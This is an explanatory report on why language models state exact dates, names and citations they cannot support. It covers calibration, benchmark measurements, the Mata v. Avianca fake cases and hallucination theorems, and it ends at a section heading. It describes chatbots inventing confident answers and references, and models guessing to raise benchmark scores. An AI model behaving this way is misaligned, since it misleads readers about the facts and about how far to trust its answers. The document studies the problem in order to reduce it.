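# Why language models prefer confident specific details over vague hedged ones

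## What a model can do when it is unsure of a detail

When large language models lack the answer to a question, they often produce an exact name, date, figure or citation anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In November 2025, they asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", adding that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. All three answers are wrong, and none includes an "I don't know" or a request for more context.

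The letters do have a meaning in genetics. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) uses them for the PanGenome Graph Builder, software that represents the variation among many genomes as one graph. A chatbot that didn't know this could still have said something true, such as "an abbreviation from some technical field", but few people would have found that useful.

Researchers call such confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Newer models know more than the three in the example, but a model that knows more does not necessarily overclaim less. In the autumn 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

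### Four answers to one question

Birth dates are a convenient test case because they can be given at different levels of precision, usually called granularity. "14 March 1879" is finer-grained than "1879", which is finer-grained than "the 19th century". *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives the example of a model that is unsure of the day Albert Einstein was born but not the year. Several answers drawn from the model disagree about the day and month, but all fall in 1879.

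The Einstein example is a little artificial, because his birthday appears in print so often that models seldom get it wrong. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) report a real case in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*. In December 2023 they asked ChatGPT several times when a man named Mark Bils was born, and the answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The year was right every time, but the day and month were always wrong.

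A model that is sure only of the year can guess the day and month, and write "10 March 1879". The reader gets a complete date, with no sign that part of it is a guess. If the model has no information beyond the year, the guess has about a 1-in-365 chance of being right. The day and month are then unsupported detail, meaning specifics that the model states although its knowledge does not single them out. They are hard to catch because a reader who checks the year will find it correct and may trust the rest.

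A model can hedge by adding a word or phrase that marks doubt but leaves the claim itself unchanged, as in "probably 10 March 1879". This warns the reader and still gives the model's best guess, which is useful to someone who intends to look the date up. However, the reader may ignore the "probably" and treat the date as certain.

A model that is unsure of an exact date can give only the year, such as "1879", which is more likely to be correct because it claims less. Ellinger and Groh score dates by how far they narrow a window of a thousand years, on a logarithmic scale where an exact day earns 1. By their formula, a correct year earns about 0.54 and a correct decade about 0.36, so the year carries slightly more than half of the information in the full date. This is a reasonable general measure, but how much a reader loses depends on what they need, since a historian of physics may need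 only the decade, while someone planning an anniversary needs the day.

The model's remaining option is to abstain by saying "I don't know." This cannot mislead anyone about Einstein's birthday, but as Ellinger and Groh point out, it discards the model's partial knowledge, so the reader doesn't even learn the year. When a model's answers have nothing in common, not even the century, abstaining discards very little.

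Hedging and coarsening are different kinds of caution, though people often treat them as the same. "Probably 10 March 1879" does not show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt, so the reader cannot tell which part is safe to use. "1879" gives only the part the model considers safe, but it does not show how confident the model is in the year, and if the year is wrong, the answer is as false as a guess at the full date. A model can combine the two approaches, as in "1879, probably in the spring".

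A cautious phrase may do little to correct a false claim, as ChatGPT's reply about PGGB shows. The reply began with the true caveat that the letters can mean different things depending on context, but then gave the invented expansion as one of the most common meanings.

### What a cooperative speaker would do

People face the same choice all the time, and the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how they handle it. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he starts from the observation that conversation is normally cooperative, and derives a set of maxims that speakers expect each other to follow. Two of them apply here. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the exchange requires. Under the maxim of quality, they should try to say what is true, which includes the rule "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."

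An unsure speaker may be unable to give as much information as the listener needs without going beyond the evidence. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one of them wants to visit a friend, C, on the way. He asks, "Where does C live?" and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The speaker knows that this is less informative than the questioner needs. The questioner assumes that the speaker is still cooperating, and concludes that the speaker does not know which town C lives in and so could not give a more exact answer without going beyond the evidence.

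Unsupported detail is harmful because a reader who assumes that people have grounds for what they say will take an exact date as a sign that the speaker knows it. If a model wrongly gives Einstein's birthday as "10 March 1879", the reader is misled about both the date and how reliable the answer is.

Yona and colleagues describe how people naturally adjust the precision of an answer to what they know. Someone asked for a birth date will give the full date for their own son, may give the year or decade for a celebrity, and will say they do not know a stranger's. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, apply the idea to language models and call the move from a specific answer to a more general one a "Gricean retreat". In their example, a speaker who knows little about the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper can fall back on "an Australian", "a cyclist" or, most generally,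 "a person".

If truth were the only standard, the vaguest answer would always be safest. But Grice's maxim of Quantity also requires speakers to be informative enough. Together, the maxims of Quality and Quantity suggest roughly that a speaker should give the most specific answer for which they have adequate evidence. Grice does not say how much evidence is adequate. He does remark that a speaker is blamed less for being long-winded than for saying something he believes to be false, and he considers, without quite adopting, the view that the other maxims apply only once a speaker is being truthful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) cites a similar ranking in the company's guidelines for its models, which state that indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

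Grice was describing people, who learn these habits in childhood. A language model has whatever habits its training produces.

### How developers make a model

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts the model to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is called a base model. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "Mark Bils was born on", several months may be about equally probable, so one run can produce March and another May.

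A base model continues text. It does not reliably answer questions, so developers put it through further stages, together known as post-training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out the standard sequence:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers and learns to imitate them.
2. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank or compare them. These comparisons are preference data. Developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
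3. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

Developers usually repeat this loop several times, and they vary it. Some methods train directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, names Direct Preference Optimization as the best known of these methods. In some setups, another language model makes the comparisons instead of a person.

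The textbook notes that a comparison may not show how strongly the rater preferred one answer. A rater who found "10 March 1879" slightly better than "1879" is recorded the same way as one who found it far better. The comparison also doesn't show whether the rater looked up the date.

Most companies publish little about how they carry out these stages, but in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate versions for a whole family of models. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on a further 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then extended the length of text the models could handle. Post-training followed, with supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. These stages, which teach a model how to answer people, took roughly nine of the larger model's 56 or so days of training,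 a short time compared with pretraining, which teaches it to continue text.

Developers also choose among many possible versions of a model, and they do much of this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Ettinger and colleagues built a suite of benchmarks to guide decisions about the base model, and tested options on small models before committing to large ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize benchmark scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms, and when they pick a final model. If so, a scoring rule can shape a model's behaviour even when the model never trains on the test.

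### Calibration

Researchers cannot directly observe how sure a model is of a detail such as a date, so they need indirect measures. Ellinger and Groh list the usual ones: the probability that the model assigns to its answer, the agreement among repeated answers, and the model's own assessment of whether it is right. None of these guarantees that the answer is true, since a model that has learned a false association may repeat it every time with high confidence.

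Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of being right. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated at the 70 percent level if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain.

Suppose a model partly knows the birth dates of 100 people. For each person, it assigns a probability of 10 percent to its best guess at the full date and 90 percent to its best guess at the year. If it is calibrated for both, about 10 of the full dates and 90 of the years will be correct. About 90 of its 100 answers will therefore be false if it always writes the full date, compared with about 10 if it always writes only the year. Its knowledge and calibration are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how specific its answers are.

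Good calibration does not by itself stop a model from giving unsupported details, and a calibration score can be a poor measure of how often it gives them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrong, assign zero confidence to each answer, and have no calibration error.

Calibration can also change during training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. The test used multiple-choice questions with options A to D, so the model could not give a less specific answer, and the result is only indirect evidence about dates and names.

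### Proposed causes and the evidence on them

Researchers have proposed several causes for the preference for specifics, and more than one of them could be at work:

- Writers of online text usually mean to inform, so the text is full of specifics, and Srinivas and colleagues suggest that models pick up the same habit.
- Next-word training produces errors on arbitrary facts that the training text states only rarely, a claim for which Kalai and colleagues offer a mathematical proof.
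- A model may register internally that a subject is unfamiliar and yet not use that signal when it settles on how specific to be.
- Human raters may prefer exact and confident answers, and reward models may learn this taste from them.
- Most benchmarks give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so a model that guesses gets a higher score.

Several very different kinds of evidence bear on this question. Counts of unsupported details establish how common the habit is, but they fit any of these causes. Proofs show what must happen under stated assumptions, which real training may or may not meet. Researchers have also examined models' internal activity, audited reward models and preference data, asked people to judge precise and hedged answers, and calculated which answers a given scoring rule favours. In the most direct tests, researchers make answers less specific after a model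 has written them, or change one part of the training and see whether the habit grows or shrinks.

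## Measurements of how often models state details they cannot support

To show that a model has stated an unsupported detail, researchers need to know whether the answer was wrong, whether the model warned that it might be wrong, and whether it could have given a correct but less specific answer. Few tests record all three. Published error rates range from a few percent to more than 80 percent, partly because models differ and partly because researchers divide the errors by different totals.

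### Wrong answers without a hedge

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its subject removed. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?", but the answer key stayed the same. Nobody can answer the shortened version reliably without knowing which chief the user means, so a sensible reply asks for the name.

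The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7 percent of the shortened questions. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for the full questions. But they attempted fewer of the shortened questions, so wrong answers as a share of all questions fell slightly, from 38.5 to 34.5 percent.

Across both versions, raters counted 75.3 percent of the wrong answers as unhedged, with a range from 60.8 percent for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5 percent for Nemotron 3 Super. They rated phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedged and words such as "definitely" as assertive. A middle level covered plain statements and weaker qualifiers such as "likely" and "generally", so some of the 75.3 percent may have contained a "likely", which many readers would take as a hedge. Only 2.1 percent of the wrong answers were assertive.

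The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7 percent of answers) than when they were right (11.1 percent). To measure how much a reader could learn from this, Sadi and colleagues calculated the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more doubtfully than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 would mean that the wrong answer always has the more doubtful wording, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The models scored 0.56. Most pairs are ties, since at these hedging rates neither answer contains a hedge in about two-thirds of them. A reader who trusted every unhedged answer would have been misled about 40 percent of the time.

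Models have to guess the subject of a shortened question, but this did not change the wording of their answers much. They hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3 percent of their wrong answers to full ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions mentioned an assumption or pointed out that something was missing.

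Sadi and colleagues changed many of their labels after scoring. The two raters had agreed closely, but both had marked replies such as "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as incorrect, although the scoring rules counted them as abstentions. After an AI-assisted review of 468 replies, the researchers relabelled 247, all but nine of which were replies to shortened questions. Nearly all of the 33.7 percent clarification rate comes from this correction. The correction looks right, because a request for information is not a false claim, but it shows how easily good behaviour can be scored as error. The researchers published the original label beside each new one. The raters also scored hedging twice, because they agreed only moderately the first time.

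Every question came with an instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have led the models to leave out hedges they would otherwise have written. Sadi and colleagues tried no other instruction, so their data can't be used to measure this effect. Fourteen questions were faulty because they referred to answer options that the models never saw. Excluding those questions left the main pattern in place, with error rates of 34.1 percent for full questions and 48.8 percent for shortened ones.

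Sadi and colleagues limit their claims to the models' behaviour. They note that the pattern fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that benchmarks reward guessing, but it would look the same if the models had learned to make flat statements from encyclopedias, or from raters who disliked hedges.

### Answers finer than the model's knowledge

An answer can lack a hedge without being too precise. A model that names the wrong tribe, for example, may have had no useful answer that was less specific. In 2024, Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ to test precision. The answer key in an ordinary test usually holds only the most specific answer. If the key lists "Barbican Centre" as the home of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, a model that answers "London" gets no credit, although the Barbican Centre is in London.

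GRANOLA-EQ has a list of correct answers for each of its 12,452 questions, ordered from most to least specific. For example, the answers to where Fiona Lewis was born are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A language model wrote the less specific answers using short descriptions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Yona and colleagues checked 358 answers by hand and found no false ones, though a few were uninformative, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer.

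Each reply receives two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the reply matches any answer on the list and 0 otherwise. Informativeness is exp(−λ(*i* − 1)) for a match at level *i*, where level 1 is the most specific answer and λ sets how quickly the score falls. With λ at about 0.7, each step toward a coarser answer halves the score. A model that always answers "England" can therefore be accurate but not very informative.

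Yona and colleagues tested PaLM 2, a family of Google models, with standard methods of generating answers. For the larger model, 49.5 percent of replies matched the most specific answer, 5.6 percent matched only a less specific one, and 44.9 percent matched none of the listed answers. The 5.6 percent figure may be small because the model rarely fell back on less specific answers, or because it had no less specific knowledge to fall back on.

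DRAG is a procedure that draws several answers from a model and states only what they have in common. When the researchers used it, the gain in accuracy from accepting coarser answers rose from about 5 percentage points to nearly 20. This suggests that the models could have given correct but coarser answers to many questions where their ordinary answers gave wrong specifics.

Much of that knowledge concerned obscure subjects. Yona and colleagues grouped the questions by the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Accuracy on the most specific answer dropped steeply as subjects became less popular, but accuracy with DRAG leveled off when a correct answer at any level of detail counted. For example, a model may be able to give the country where a minor composer was born but not the town.

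Coarse answers are also easier to guess, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. A model could say "Russia" because a name sounds Russian. Some of the 20 points may therefore reflect good guesses rather than stored facts, and the experiment cannot separate the two. PaLM 2 is also an old model, but recent work on newer models had similar results. Ellinger and Groh trained four of them to give only as much detail as their repeated answers agreed on. The share of correct answers about dates, including coarse ones, rose in all four models, by 9 to 42 percentage points.

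GRANOLA-EQ requires a prepared list of answers. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that needs no answer key and works on any text. Lower scores mean finer detail. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States" scores 55, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

Granuscore uses a model that represents concepts as points in a mathematical space, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones farther out. The software measures how far each noun phrase in a text is from the centre and compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference points. A second model, trained on GRANOLA-EQ, turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 100, and the software averages the scores over the text. Given two answers of different granularity to the same GRANOLA-EQ question, Granuscore ranked them correctly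 89 percent of the time, while ranking them by word count did barely better than chance.

Ellinger and colleagues used Granuscore, on which lower scores mean finer detail, to rate several open-weight models' replies to 16,689 questions from four benchmarks. Wrong answers were slightly finer than correct ones, averaging 66.0 compared with 69.6. But the models also failed more often on questions that called for fine detail. The expected answers averaged 45.8 where the models were wrong and 59.4 where they were right, so the scores don't show that the models went wrong by being too specific.

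The wrong replies were about 20 points coarser than the expected answer, and the correct replies only about 10. Part of both gaps may arise because models write sentences, which contain general words, while answer keys contain only names and dates. Ellinger and colleagues conclude that models often stay at the level of detail the question implies and do not adjust it to their confidence. Their data fit this conclusion better than the stronger claim that models add detail nobody asked for. When they tried to predict failures from the gap between the reply and the expected answer alone, they reached an AUROC of 0.62.

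Granuscore is a rough measure. Ellinger and Groh later had two people compare the granularity of 200 pairs of answers, then checked the automatic scores against the judgments the two agreed on. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Granuscore reached 0.26, word count reached 0.38, and the two combined reached 0.48. The two people reached only 0.55 with each other before discussing their disagreements. A difference of 3.6 points between wrong and correct answers is therefore weak evidence on its own, even across thousands of questions.

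### Error rates for recent commercial models

For the leading commercial models, most published figures come from tests that separate errors from abstentions and do not measure how precise an answer is. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers fields such as law, health and software engineering, gives three figures for each model:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
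- **The hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. That total includes wrong answers, partial answers and questions the model did not attempt.
- **The net score** is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so that abstaining costs nothing.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes the questions a model answered correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 72.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, which answered 67.2 percent of the test questions correctly. The model gave wrong answers to 72.6 percent of the remaining questions, or about 24 percent of all questions.

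The same arithmetic works for other models. The table includes two results from the first edition of the test, which Artificial Analysis published in November 2025. All figures are percentages, and rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Partial or no answer | Published hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 |
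| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 65 | 22 | 13 | 64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11 |

The first two columns for Gemini 4 Carbon follow from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11 percent. Its row comes from version 1.1 of the test, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so it is only roughly comparable with the other rows.

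Grok 4 and Claude Fable 5 have the same hallucination rate, but Grok 4 gave wrong answers to nearly twice as many questions. The rate measures what a model tends to do when it lacks the right answer. The share of wrong answers among all questions, or among attempted questions, is a better measure of how often an answer will be false.

A model's knowledge and its tendency to guess also vary separately. GPT-5 and Grok 4 showed equal knowledge on this test, but GPT-5 guessed more. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1, but still had the best net score on the version 1.1 leaderboard because it gave no full answer to more than a third of the questions. Gemini 4 Argon, a related model, had a hallucination rate of only 4 percent.

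A low rate does not always mean a model is good, because a model that declines nearly every question will rarely be wrong but will be of little use. On an earlier version of the board, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Newer versions of a model sometimes guess more. Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 2 percent more of the questions correctly than Claude Fable 5 and about 2 percent more incorrectly, and its net score did not change. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports a similar change from Mythos 5. The newer model abstained less often on questions it had to answer from memory, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. The Decoder likewise attributed Claude Opus 5's 50 percent hallucination rate to its tendency to answer more often when uncertain.

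Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Unlike an error rate, this finding concerns the model's own uncertainty as well as whether the answer was true, so it comes close to the definition of an unsupported detail.

None of these comparisons identifies a cause. A developer may change the training text, the preference data and the rewards together between two versions, and a published rate reflects the combined result. AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong answers, and Fable 5.1 gained nothing on it by guessing more, so this result does not support the explanation that guessing rose in response to benchmarks that reward it.

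### Rates that developers report themselves

Developers also publish hallucination rates from their own tests, which are harder to interpret. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a rate of 4.2 percent. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company changed the figure to 2 percent within hours and later restored the original. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and the test run.

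A difference of a few percentage points is large when the whole rate is 4.2 percent. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that Astra's system card contains "barely any details about the evaluation" and does not give the number of test items. Without knowing the denominator OpenAI used, nobody can compare its 4.2 percent with the 4 percent that Artificial Analysis reports for Gemini 4 Argon. Astra did much better than its predecessor in both versions of the figures, so the improvement is more believable than either number.

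The error rate for long answers also depends on whether one counts claims or whole responses. Aigazine, a news site, describes a test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, an older model. About 0.8 percent of the model's claims were incorrect, while 5.8 percent of its responses contained at least one major error. Both figures can describe the same answers because a response contains many claims, and one major error is enough to count the whole response as faulty. The larger figure is more relevant to someone who relies on a whole answer.

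The difficulty of the questions matters as much as the total. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on deliberately obscure questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1 percent and replied "Unsure" on 55.2 percent. It was right on 70.2 percent of SimpleQA Verified, an easier test of short factual answers. A model can evidently abstain often when it cannot answer most of the questions.

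At the other extreme, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own life, which let him check the answers himself, and found that several invented nothing. The GPT-5 family was among them, although GPT-5 answered about half of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong. A single biography covers few facts, and a model can avoid errors by writing little. Each AA-Omniscience question is about one particular fact, so a model without that fact must either guess or admit ignorance.

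### Fabricated references

A journal citation gives the authors, title, year, volume and page numbers, and readers normally take it as proof that the source exists. A model that has learned only the outline of some research could write "several studies from the 1990s found this". If it writes a complete citation instead, every detail has to be right, and it may cite a work that does not exist. This happens even in fields whose main works appear often in the training text.

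In the best-known early measurement, from 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and then looked up all 636 citations. They found that 55 percent of the works cited by GPT-3.5 and 18 percent of those cited by GPT-4 did not exist. Many of the citations to real works also contained substantial errors. These models answered from memory and are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

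In 2023, two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, cited six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The detail did so much damage because named decisions with docket numbers looked like real precedents, whereas a vague statement that courts had ruled this way before would have prompted a request for examples.

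Invented citations also appear in scientific papers. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 of them in some 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That was around 1 percent of the several thousand papers accepted. Neither this count nor the court case shows how often models invent references, because both include only inventions that authors failed to remove and someone later caught, and nobody knows how many references the authors had asked for.

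A false reference can mislead other models once it is in circulation. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models claims with and without citations. When they added a fabricated citation to a true claim, the rate of false output rose by 3 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Real citations also raised the rate in six of the seven models. The experiment measures how models react to citations they read, not how often they invent their own.

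### Models that can search

A model with a search tool can copy a reference from a page it has just found, which should make invented works rarer, but the page may not support the claim. Khurana and colleagues cite research by Dassen and colleagues on systems that retrieve documents before answering. For up to 57 percent of the citations in those systems, the model had first produced its answer and then looked for a source to attach. Such a reference can be genuine, so a reader who checks only that it exists will find nothing wrong.

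Search does not guarantee an accurate account of the source either. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, tests by the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45 percent of the cases examined. That figure covers every kind of misrepresentation, so at most 45 percent of the cases involved unsupported detail. The tests also differ from AA-Omniscience, which requires the model to recall facts. An assistant summarizing the news can misreport a figure even when the correct one is in the source text.

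Both kinds of test bear on whether a model decides to search. Artificial Analysis suggests that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may be especially suitable for work with tools, because their abstentions show when to look something up. A model that gives an exact date whenever someone asks for one provides no such signal, and may not look up the correct date.

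## The mathematics of next-word training and rarely stated facts

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing back to pretraining. They prove that a base model that fits its training text well will state falsehoods about facts the text rarely mentions, even if everything in the text is true. Their proof shows that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

### Writing true statements and recognizing them

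Suppose there is a finite set of plausible statements, such as every claim that a certain person was born on a certain day. Some are valid and the rest are errors. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains only valid ones. A trained model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate, meaning how often it will write an error, is the total probability of the errors.

They then define a task called "is it valid", in which a classifier has to tell valid statements from errors. Half of the test examples are valid statements, in the same proportions as in the training text. The other half are errors, all equally likely.

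A language model's probabilities can be used to classify statements as valid or erroneous. If there are |E| possible errors, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

If |V| is the number of valid statements, the theorem is:

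error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each correct one. The term δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and how often those statements occur in the training text. In a more general version that covers questions and answers, the first correction is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.

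The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

- **Accepted errors.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The classifier accepts it only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.
- **Rejected valid statements.** Valid statements make up half of the test, so twice the share of these mistakes equals the share of the training text that falls below the threshold. A calibrated model places about as much probability below the threshold as the text does. Valid statements can absorb very little of it, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

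The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate, as the example of a single birthday shows. Suppose the training text always gives dates, and a model that knows nothing about a person gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The classifier rejects them all, so it misclassifies the true date, which makes up half of the test. With two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

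The theorem has to allow for models that never make errors. In their March 2026 lecture notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo check it against a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Its error rate is zero, but its miscalibration, δ, is close to 1 because "I don't know" appears only occasionally in the training text. A model that only repeats sentences from its training text also avoids errors, but it is miscalibrated because it gives no probability to true statements missing from that text.

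In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model cannot be both calibrated and free of error on facts it has no way to learn. This does not mean that all language models must hallucinate. They describe a simple program that never would. It uses a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

### Why pretraining makes models calibrated

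The argument would matter little if real models were badly calibrated after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small δ. Pretraining minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the training text. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 70 percent of the text, but the model gives them 60 percent of its probability. Multiplying their probabilities by 1 + *a*, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, changes the loss at a rate of 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 for small *a*. The size of this rate is δ. Whenever δ is not zero, a small adjustment of this kind reduces the loss. Training consists of many such adjustments, so it should shrink δ if the model is flexible enough to make this one.

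A small δ is a weak requirement, since it compares the model with the text at just one threshold. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability meets it.

The theorem also requires calibration over statements, not over words. An earlier version of the theory, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), illustrates the difference with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. These models are calibrated word by word but mostly write gibberish. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that modern base models are remarkably well calibrated on the meaning of their answers to open-ended questions, although pretraining scores only tokens. That evidence covers four datasets and uses a related measure of calibration rather than δ, but it is closer to the theorem's assumption than OpenAI's multiple-choice test of GPT-4.

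### Facts that the text states once

Calculating a number from the theorem requires knowing how hard it is to recognize valid statements. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so misclassification is rare. Kalai and colleagues separately model facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, as "arbitrary facts". In their model, each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a list and independently of the answers to other questions. When a question appears in the training text, it is followed by the right answer with some probability and otherwise by an abstention.

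If the training text never answers a question, the model has no basis for choosing an answer. To prove this, Kalai and colleagues treat the correct answer as if it were picked at random after training, which they can do because the trained model cannot depend on an answer it never saw. Whatever the classifier accepts or rejects, it will then be wrong on half of the test examples for that question, on average. Doubling the classifier's error rate to get the model's gives an error rate of one on such questions. The model's overall error rate must therefore be roughly the chance that a new piece of text states a fact the training text never stated.

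Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often a new statement will contain a fact missing from a large collection, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If one statement is removed at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere in the rest is exactly the share of statements whose fact occurs only once. The removed statement can stand in for a new one, so this share also estimates how often the next statement will contain a new fact. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements are each the only one about that person, about 20 percent of further birthday statements should be about people the collection does not cover.

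Kalai and colleagues call this share of statements the singleton rate. If a collection gives one celebrity's birthday 91 times and nine other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 9 percent, because 9 of the 100 statements give a birthday that appears only once, even though 90 percent of the people appear only once.

For *N* training examples, the arbitrary-facts theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99 percent:

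error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If the number of wrong answers varies between questions, the formula uses the smallest number. The 2 stands for the two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention. The term with *N* accounts for chance in which facts appeared in the training text.

Suppose the singleton rate is 20 percent, there are 364 wrong dates, the model is calibrated, and *N* is 100 million. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third 1.5, which leaves a lower bound of about 18 percent. With fewer examples, the allowance for luck grows and the bound weakens:

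| Training examples | Allowance for luck (percentage points) | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 18.9% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% |
| 10 million | 4.2 | 15.3% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% |
| 100,000 | 32.9 | none |

Below about 330,000 examples, the formula gives a negative minimum error rate, so it guarantees nothing. This does not mean that a model with less training text makes fewer errors. For 100 million examples, Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most 20.1 percent, with the same 99 percent probability, so the true minimum is close to the singleton rate. Their shorthand, that a singleton rate of 20 percent means errors on at least 20 percent of birthdays, leaves out the corrections.

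The theorem fits the observation that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since training text repeats them so often that their singleton rate is practically zero. But obituaries and the minutes of town meetings are full of details that appear nowhere else. A larger collection does not necessarily lower the singleton rate, because it adds new rare facts as well as repetitions of old ones. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, no matter how large the dataset is. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which turns some repeated facts into singletons.

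### From abstaining to giving less detail

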